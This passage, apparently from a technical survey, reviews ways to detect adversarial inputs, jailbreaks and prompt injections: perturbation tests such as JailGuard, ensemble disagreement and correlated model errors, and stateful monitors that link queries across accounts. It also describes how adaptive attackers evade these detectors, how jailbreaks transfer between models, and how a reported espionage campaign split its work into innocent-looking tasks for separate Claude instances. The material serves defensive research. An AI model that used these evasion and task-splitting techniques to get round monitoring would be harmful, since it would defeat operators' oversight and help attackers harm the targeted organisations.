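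No alteration worked against every attack. The 2 × 2 median filter restored the correct label for 38% of images from the simplest attack and 89% from another. Against one attack that changes only a few pixels, it restored 84%, while reducing colour depth to 4 bits restored 8%. Feature squeezing therefore uses the largest difference among several copies. Wei and Liu tested only 100 images per attack, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

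Each simplified copy requires one extra prediction, so using three copies takes four times as much computation, which is practical for a small image model. Later in 2017, Warren He and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers could evade feature squeezing.

Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann proposed a more statistical version in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). It adds random noise to the image and measures which class gains. Write $F_k(x)$ for the raw score that the network gives class $k$ before converting scores to probabilities. If the network predicts class $y$, the test calculates for every other class $z$ how much $z$ gains on $y$ when noise $\eta$ is added:

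$$g_z(x,\eta) = \big[F_z(x+\eta)-F_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[F_z(x)-F_y(x)\big].$$

The test averages this gain over many random draws of noise. It then subtracts the average gain for clean images predicted as $y$ and divides by the standard deviation of those gains. It flags the image if the result is above the threshold for any class $z$.

Suppose the network gives an altered stop sign a score of 8 for "speed limit" and 6 for "stop". On noisy copies, the average scores are 6 and 7, so "stop" goes from 2 points behind to 1 ahead, a gain of 3. If "stop" gains 0.5 on average for real speed limit signs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then a gain of 3 is 5 standard deviations above the average.

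Comparing each pair of classes with its own normal range partly addresses the problem that Bagnall and colleagues had with harmless noise, because a small gain for a class that is easily confused with another should not set off an alarm. The test also hints at the input's class before the attack, which is probably the class that gains most. Each noisy copy needs an extra prediction, so averaging over many copies soon takes a lot of computation. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers could evade this test too.

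### Altered copies of a prompt

The same approach can work on text if the alterations preserve the meaning of harmless prompts. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that successful attacks on language models tend to be fragile. Attackers find them through long searches or build them from elaborate templates, and small changes can make them fail. A harmless question usually gets much the same answer after a few stray characters are added.

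For a text prompt, JailGuard works as follows:

1. It makes eight altered copies. For each copy it chooses at random between adding punctuation (24% of the time), inserting short strings of characters (52%), and translating the prompt into another language and back (24%).
2. The protected model answers every copy.
3. JailGuard converts the answers into embeddings and calculates the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of each pair.
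4. It divides the similarities of each answer $i$ by their sum, which gives a distribution $Q_i$ describing how answer $i$ relates to all eight.
5. It compares each pair of distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and flags the prompt if any value reaches a threshold, set at 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5.

The formulas for the last two steps are

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m S_{im}}, \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

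One unusual answer out of eight can be enough for JailGuard to flag a prompt. Suppose the other seven answers are practically identical. If the eighth has a similarity of 0.9 to them, the largest divergence is 0.0025, and the prompt passes. If its similarity is 0.7, the largest divergence is 0.031, and JailGuard flags the prompt.

JailGuard inserts the strings only partly at random. It alters characters five times as often in sentences full of words that are frequent in the prompt, because role-play jailbreaks often repeat a character's name or rules. If the model refuses all eight copies, the answers are almost identical and the divergence is close to 0, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags the prompt regardless of the score. This rule catches attacks that fail on every copy, but it also flags any harmless prompt that the model wrongly refuses.

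Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 text prompts, of which 4,000 were jailbreaks or prompt injections and 6,000 were harmless, and on 1,000 prompts with images, of which 400 were attacks. It classified 86.1% of the text prompts and 82.9% of the image prompts correctly. Its accuracy on text was 12 to 26 percentage points higher than that of earlier defences. The final system mixes several alterations because different ones suited different attacks. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, worked best against simple injections but badly against jailbreak templates.

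The overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about the 60% of text prompts that were harmless. Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard judged over 80% of harmless prompts correctly, so its false-positive rate could be almost 20%. If the rate was 15%, the overall accuracy implies a detection rate of about 88%, and an alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by about six. On a service where 0.1% of prompts are hostile, only about 1 alarm in 170 would then be real.

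The selection of attacks may also have helped. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the target model, which is reasonable because failed attacks do little harm. But language models answer partly at random, so some of these attacks may have succeeded by luck, and the model's answers to them would have varied even without alterations.

JailGuard also depends on attacks being fragile, and some are not. For example, rephrasing the question did little to expose the trigger names in the quirky models. An attacker who explains a forbidden request in plain, robust language may cause just as little variation in the model's responses.

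Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their data to choose the mix of alterations. They recommend retuning the settings for each system and warn that performance may drop on new attacks.

JailGuard has the model write eight complete answers before it can answer the user, so each request needs about nine times the usual computation. With four copies instead of eight, accuracy did not fall much, but each request still needs about five times the usual computation. An operator could avoid most of this extra computation by checking only suspicious prompts. If a probe that needs little computation forwarded 8% of traffic for further checking, as in Google's tests with Gemini, the eight extra answers would raise total computation by about 64% instead of 800%. JailGuard would then miss any attack that the probe did not forward.

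## When agreement survives an attack, or breaks without one

A disagreement between models multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If the models disagree on 50% of attacks and 5% of harmless inputs, the ratio is 10. If they disagree on 15% of both, it is 1, and a disagreement is no evidence of an attack. In the first case, agreement multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so it only roughly halves them.

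Attacks that fool every model in the same way lower the detection rate, and harmless inputs on which the models disagree raise the false-positive rate. Researchers have measured both effects, though mostly for purposes other than security.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers used disagreement as a warning decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the system runs all the versions and compares their outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

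The method relies on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

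Six of the students' programs never failed, and the rest were right in more than 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

Programs written by students at different universities still failed on the same cases. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from California, failed on all of those too. A system that compared only these two would never have had a correct output to compare with program 8's errors. The two might still have disagreed by being wrong in different ways, since each case required 241 results, but Knight and Leveson counted only failures, not matching outputs.

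However, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so comparing all of them would have exposed every failure. Few projects could afford to write that many programs, and few AI services could afford to run that many models.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

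Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused their critics of misdescribing it. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

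*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students and found that groups of three programs were more reliable on average than single ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, cites a trial with agent-written programs in which voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites work in which mixing different models brought less than half the improvement predicted by the usual calculation, which assumes that the models' errors are independent.

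### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used data from a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

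On Helm, average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design.

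Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An operator who chose these models because they had different makers would have been running practically the same model twice.

The chance rates assume that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, but some wrong options are more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one false option was attractive. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarities between models. Whatever the cause, a detector that relies on disagreement cannot catch an error that all the models share.

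Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines the observed and chance agreement differently. The observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities, averaged over all questions. For the chance agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. If every question has $m$ options, then

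$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

Suppose a question has four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.8 on average. The chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, then CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 would mean the models agree only as much as their accuracy implies.

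Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues did not establish the cause, and they tested only multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for free text.

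Wrong answer keys might explain part of this pattern. If a key is wrong, two accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the benchmark will mark both as making the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where 15 small models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Possible key errors affected 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions hardly changed the average error. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. At that correlation, 30 answers from 30 different models would be worth about as much as 1.65 independent answers.

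That conversion uses a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

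A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent models with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. Items that people also found hard explained only 6.8% of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if the models were independent. On 29 of these they also gave the same wrong answer, so a detector that looked for disagreement would have missed them.

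These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and two models that both misread a legal question might still react differently to a jailbreak. The results give a plausible range for correlated failure under attack, but an operator would need to measure it by running attacks on the models in use.

### Three models under attack

To see how correlated failure affects detection, suppose an operator runs three models, and each attack has a 20% chance of fooling any one of them. The models can give only two possible answers, so those fooled by an attack agree with each other.

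If the models fail independently, the attack fools at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$ and all three with probability $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. It fools only one or two of them, making the models disagree, with probability 48.0%. The operator therefore sees a disagreement in 48.0/48.8, or 98%, of the attacks that fool at least one model.

Now suppose that 15% of attacks fool all three models through a shared weakness. To keep the overall rate at 20%, each of the other attacks must have a chance $q$ of fooling any one model, with

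$$0.15 + 0.85\,q = 0.20, \qquad q \approx 0.059.$$

Only 14.1% of attacks now split the models, and 29.1% fool at least one. The operator sees a disagreement in 48% of these.

The next table also includes an intermediate case, in which the shared weakness is just large enough to produce the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured.

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.39 | 15% shared weakness |
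|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool at least one model | 48.8% | 38.3% | 29.1% |
| Attacks that fool all three | 0.8% | 9.1% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that split the models | 48.0% | 29.2% | 14.1% |
| Splits among attacks that fool any model | 98% | 76% | 48% |
| Splits among attacks that fool one particular model | 96% | 55% | 25% |
| Splits among attacks that fool at least two | 92% | 28% | 5% |

The bottom two rows are probably more useful to an operator. If customers see only one model's answers, an attack matters when it fools that model, and with the 15% shared weakness only a quarter of such attacks cause a disagreement. If customers see the majority's answer, only one successful attack in 20 causes a disagreement.

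In the 15% case, an attack that fools one model has a 76% probability of fooling any other. This is realistic because some attacks transfer between models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that prompt injections that had worked on one of its models worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models that represent text similarly.

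The likelihood ratio falls too. If 5% of harmless inputs split the three models, a split multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.6 when failures are independent, by 5.8 at a correlation of 0.39, and by 2.8 with the 15% shared weakness. If 15% of harmless inputs split the models, the 2.8 drops to 0.94, so a split would make an attack slightly less likely.

An operator can improve these numbers by choosing models that fail differently, even if some are less accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% that answers a question correctly, while a group with an average of 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its members are GPT models with the same blind spot. Buying models from several companies is a poor substitute for measuring whether they fail differently because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, companies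 train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

### Harmless reasons to disagree

Models often disagree on harmless inputs, which makes correlated failure matter more. Ambiguous questions are one cause. If someone asks when to visit Georgia, one model may describe the country and another the American state. The nine models were unanimous on only 319 of Kohli's 1,000 items, none of which was an attack, so at least one model disagreed with the others on 68% of them. If a detector flagged every disagreement at that rate, a flag would multiply the odds of an attack by less than 1.5, even if the detector caught every attack. Disagreement is probably less common in normal use, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

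Raising the threshold, for example from one dissenting model to three, would remove many of these alarms. But the detector would then miss attacks that fool only one or two models, which are the easiest to catch by comparing outputs.

Models with different safety training also disagree about borderline requests. If one of three models refuses 30% of harmless questions about medication and the other two answer them all, the disagreement looks exactly like a jailbreak that worked on two models and failed on the third. The operator could set a higher threshold for medical questions, but that would make real attacks on the same subject harder to detect.

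An update to one model can raise disagreement across all traffic, even if users behave as before. On a service with 10 million requests a day, an increase from 5% to 6% would add 100,000 alarms a day. The operator can check for this cause fairly easily by keeping a fixed set of old, harmless prompts and rerunning them whenever disagreement rises. If the models disagree more on those prompts than they used to, a model has changed.

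Distribution shift is harder to rule out, because the inputs really have changed. A tool trained on one hospital's patients may make less reliable predictions at another hospital whose patients differ, even though all the data are genuine. Some researchers use disagreement specifically to detect this shift.

### Detecting failing models without an attacker

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test for changes in the inputs that could make a classifier unreliable. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It trains additional classifiers to disagree with the original one on new inputs while still performing well on the old data. Disagreeing is easy if the new inputs are unfamiliar but difficult if they resemble the old ones, because what the classifiers learned from the old data then also determines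 their answers to the new inputs.

The test works as follows:

1. The operator collects a batch of new inputs, perhaps only ten, and records the original classifier's answers.
2. Detectron trains another classifier to give correct answers on the old data and to contradict the original classifier on the batch.
3. It sets aside the inputs on which the two disagree and trains a further classifier on the rest, up to a total of five.
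4. It calculates the share of the batch on which any of the new classifiers disagreed with the original.
5. It compares this share with the shares from 100 batches of normal data and raises an alarm if the new one is higher than 95% of them.

With $\mathbf P$ for the old data, $\mathbf Q$ for the new batch, $f$ for the original classifier and $g$ for a new one, the training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathbf P} -\ln g_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\in \mathbf Q}\; \frac{-1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \ln g_c(x),$$

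where $g_c(x)$ is the probability that $g$ gives to class $c$ and $N$ is the number of classes. The first part rewards correct answers on the old data. The second rewards $g$ for spreading its probability over every class except the one $f$ chose. Ginsberg and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $1/(|\mathbf Q|+1)$. With a batch of 50, disagreeing on all 50 inputs then counts for 50/51, slightly less than one correct answer on the old data, so the classifier has little reason to sacrifice accuracy in order to disagree.

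Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, wanted a test that does not need the old data or any new training once the classifier is in use. Hospitals, for example, may not be allowed to keep patient records for this purpose. Their method, D3M, gives the classifier a final layer that produces a range of plausible predictions for each input. It draws $K$ alternative sets of predictions for a batch of $m$ inputs and calculates how far each set differs from the classifier's main predictions $\bar y_i$. The score is the largest difference:

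$$\tilde\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\big].$$

As with Detectron, the operator first calculates the score on many batches of normal data, then raises an alarm if a new batch scores higher than nearly all of them.

Both papers report results for tissue slides from other hospitals, heart patients from other health systems, and photos collected slightly differently from the training photos. The classifiers had become less accurate in all three cases, so an alarm was correct. The table gives the share of batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs that each method flagged.

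| Method | Photos | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 23%, 40%, 74% | 10%, 11%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 32% |
| Detectron | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

The ordinary ensemble, whose models were trained in the usual way, barely reacted to the tissue slides. Models can evidently make the same mistakes on unfamiliar data as well as on attacks. Training classifiers to disagree exposes uncertainty that would otherwise stay hidden.

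D3M's results are less consistent. On batches of 20 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also allowed D3M a false-positive rate of 10%, while Ginsberg and colleagues allowed Detectron 5%. The D3M paper's figures for competing methods match those in the Detectron paper, so its comparison probably favors D3M.

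D3M seemed able to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues used records from before 2018 to train a model to predict deaths among hospital patients, then tested it on later records. The model remained about as accurate, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then included other age groups in the test data, accuracy dropped and D3M detected the change.

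A Detectron or D3M alarm means the classifier may no longer be reliable, whether or not an attacker is responsible. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron quickly raised the alarm when a model trained on photos of light-skinned celebrities received photos of people with darker skin. An operator who took such an alarm as a sign of an attack would treat new customers as suspects because of a gap in the model's training data.

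### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Computer scientists have a theory of how to reach agreement when some participants are faulty or hostile. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem as one of Byzantine generals who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city, although some are traitors. A traitor may send different messages to different generals. A solution must ensure that all loyal generals make the same decision, and that they follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

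With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. To tolerate $f$ traitors, there must be at least

$$n = 3f + 1$$

generals. Three are too few for even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells general B to attack, and general C tells B that the commander's order was to retreat. B cannot know whether C is lying or the commander sent two different orders. With a fourth general, B has another report and can follow the majority.

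An operator who collects every model's answer directly needs only a simple majority of the models to be correct, because models do not pass on each other's answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote gives the right answer if most of the models still answer correctly on the altered input. It also proves that if models err independently and each is right more than half the time, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of models grows.

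Both results assume a limit on how many models are wrong at once. That assumption can be reasonable for a network of computers, because an intruder may have to break into each machine separately. But without any break-in, one input can make many AI models fail together.

Suppose an operator has ten models and follows the Byzantine rule, which allows for three faulty ones. If each attack has a 20% chance of fooling any one model and the failures are independent, an attack has a 12% chance of fooling more than three. With 100 models, the rule allows for 33 faulty ones, and the chance of exceeding that limit is well below 1%. But if 15% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the models share, at least 15% of attacks will exceed the limit even with a thousand models.

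The guarantee also covers only agreement among the loyal participants, not whether they are right. If every model misclassifies an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, they can all follow the protocol perfectly and still agree on the wrong answer. Byzantine protocols remain useful against other threats, such as an intruder who takes over one of the servers and changes its answers.

### Repeated splits across accounts

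A single disagreement cannot show coordination, so an operator would have to look for the same split in inputs from many seemingly unrelated accounts. Suppose the operator runs five models, and in 1 of 200 harmless requests the second model complies while the other four refuse. Among the first requests from 1,000 new accounts, this split should occur about five times. Forty occurrences would be very unlikely by chance. The same model being the exception each time is stronger evidence than the number of disagreements alone, because an attack fitted to one model should keep working on that model.

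However, this calculation treats the accounts as independent, and they may not be. An update may have made the second model more permissive. A teacher may have given a class of new users the same borderline exercise, or a news story may have prompted thousands of people to ask the same question. The operator can check for an update with the stored prompts, but an exercise or a news story would produce the same split as a real campaign, in the same accounts and at the same time. The models' answers can't distinguish between these explanations, so the operator has to examine who sent the requests, when, and how similar they were. A campaign that fools all five models would not produce the split.

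## Linking suspicious queries over time and across accounts

An operator has to keep a record of requests to compare who sent them and when. A stateful monitor keeps such a record and uses it to evaluate each new query. The first stateful monitors for AI systems looked for artificial patterns or near-copies among images. A monitor published in 2026 looks for parts of a single project spread across many users' conversations.

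### Why one request may not be enough

Suppose a service receives photos of 1,000 different road signs, all equally common. An attacker picks a sign at random and sends two slightly different photos of it. If each photo looks ordinary, a detector that judges photos separately will flag the attacker's no more often than anyone else's. But a customer who photographs signs at random will send two photos of the same sign only one time in 1,000. A detector that flags pairs showing the same sign would catch every such attack, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

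The first detector fails whatever score it uses. If single requests $x$ have the same distribution in attacks as in harmless traffic, then for every score $s$ and threshold $t$

$$P(s(x)\ge t \mid \text{attack}) = P(s(x)\ge t \mid \text{harmless}),$$

and the ROC curve is the diagonal. Any evidence has to come from how the requests relate to each other.

The same applies to a harmful project divided into innocent-looking tasks. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that an AI agent usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, while the attacker remembers them all. It reports that dividing a goal among several sessions may even get more harmful material out of a model than pursuing it in one.

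### Distances between one customer's queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tried to stop people from copying image classifiers by distillation. The copying methods of the time mixed real images with artificial ones, which the attacker generated at controlled distances from earlier queries. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's images to follow roughly a bell curve, and an attacker's distances to cluster around a few values.

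PRADA checks each customer separately:

1. When an image arrives, the classifier assigns it a class. PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored image that the customer sent in the same class.
2. It adds that distance to a list. To save work, it stores the image itself only if the distance is not unusually small.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests whether the remaining $n$ distances follow a bell curve.
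4. It raises an alarm if the result of the test falls below a threshold.

The test is the Shapiro–Wilk test. With $d_{(1)}$ for the smallest distance, $d_{(n)}$ for the largest and $\bar d$ for the average, it calculates

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_{(i)}-\bar d\right)^2},$$

where the constants $a_i$ make $W$ close to 1 for values that follow a bell curve. For three values the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 then give a $W$ of 1, while distances of 1, 1 and 3 give 0.75, the lowest value possible with three numbers.

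On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a slower one after 5,560, without any false alarms. Detection was harder on a traffic sign classifier, where a threshold that avoided false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four and raised a false alarm in only 0.1% of blocks of 50 queries. That figure leaves out one kind of honest use, a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, which set off many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be suitable for every service.

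### Near-copies from one account

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may search for an adversarial image by submitting thousands of slightly different versions and observing how the answers change. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of the finished image.

Their detector converts each image $x$ into an embedding $E(x)$, using a network trained to place rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copies of an image close together. It then finds the 50 nearest embeddings among the user's earlier queries, $E(x_{(1)})$ to $E(x_{(50)})$, and averages the distances:

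$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_{(j)})\rVert.$$

A low average means the user has already sent many images like this one. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them all in random order. That is about 50 false alarms for 50,000 images, and they acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

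When the detector raises an alarm, it clears the user's history and the operator bans the account. Chen and colleagues therefore measured success by how many accounts an attacker would use up. One attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms, and another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but an attacker who has to supply a new phone number or credit card for each account might not find the attack worthwhile.

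In both cases, the attack made no attempt to avoid the detector, which raised about one alarm for every 51 queries. That is the highest rate possible, since the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each alarm. Versions of the second attack that were adapted to the detector still set off at least 100 alarms on average. The detector can't catch an image that the attacker prepared on another model and submitted only once.

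### Fingerprints from all accounts

Banning accounts does little good if the attacker has plenty of them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each image with recent queries from every account. Doing this directly would be far too slow. On their server, comparing one ordinary photo with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead, which it produces as follows for a CIFAR-10 image:

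1. It rounds each of the image's 3,072 colour values to one of a few levels, which removes very small changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values, 3,053 in all, and puts each run through a hash function. Identical runs produce the same hash, while runs that differ in even one value produce unrelated hashes.
3. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if more than 25 of the 50 also appear in the fingerprint of an earlier image.

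A change to one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces less than one hash in the fingerprint. Two unrelated photos share very few. If two images have $N$ hashes each and differ in $D$ of them, the probability that Blacklight flags the pair is at most

$$\sum_{k=26}^{50}\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}\bigg/\binom{N}{50}.$$

For images that share 30% of their hashes, this is about 0.1%.

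Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image datasets against five attacks that search by trial and error. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within seven queries, and flagged less than 0.1% of harmless images. For four of the attacks, it flagged at least 95% of the queries. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

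On the same attacks, the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded if the attacker carried on. The low flag rate is less serious than it sounds, because the detector raises at most one alarm every 51 queries and so cannot flag more than 2%. Chen and colleagues relied on the attacker losing an account with each alarm, whereas Li and colleagues assumed that accounts are practically free.

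### Evasion and harmless repetition

Attackers who know about these three detectors can evade them. Juuti and colleagues found that evading PRADA takes between four and eleven times as many queries, and *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to several newer ways of copying a model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that the other two have also been evaded.

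Loosening the definition of a near-copy makes evasion harder but produces more false alarms, because real customers also send near-copies. A security camera may submit almost the same picture all night, which Blacklight could mistake for an attack. Researchers had tuned such detectors largely by trial until Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on their detection rate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

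Lee, Fang and Chang suggest telling the two apart by collecting similar queries and checking whether the probabilities that the model returns for them are correlated over time. An attack produces this correlation because the attacker chooses each query in response to the model's previous answers, whereas a security camera takes its next picture regardless of what the model answered. On sequences that mixed harmless queries with attacks, their detector had a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. A false-positive rate of 6% would still be too high for most services.

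### An espionage campaign in many small tasks

The parts of a divided project may not resemble each other. One request may be to list the machines on a network and another to check whether some passwords work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

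The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and combined the results. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they identified them.

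*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators found the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. This is good evidence that an operator can learn more from several sessions together than from each alone. It doesn't show that an automatic monitor would have made the connection, or made it early enough to prevent the break-ins. Anthropic said afterwards that it was prototyping systems for earlier detection.

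The campaign also sent several requests per second at its peak, faster than any person could type. This speed is only weak evidence of misuse on a service for programming agents, because honest customers' software also sends requests automatically.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor to find such campaigns while they are still under way. For each new request, it does the following:

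1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into an embedding $e$.
3. The monitor compares $e$ with the centres $c_1,\dots,c_M$ of its existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all users. It picks the most similar one, $j^{*} = \arg\max_j \langle e, c_j\rangle$. If even that similarity is below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the cluster, whose centre the monitor then updates.
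4. The monitor stores the conversation and its score in the cluster, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by suspiciousness.
5. If the request has a high score, or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious stored conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

To decide whether a cluster has enough evidence, the monitor adds up its $k$ highest scores and also requires $k$ earlier conversations above a minimum score. Suppose $k$ is 4 and the sum must reach 1.5. Four conversations with scores of 0.45, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35 add up to 1.6 and trigger a review, even though an operator would probably ignore each one separately.

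The second model is instructed to treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions security flaws. The first score could in principle be a disagreement score from several models, which would allow weak disagreements to be collected across many accounts, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

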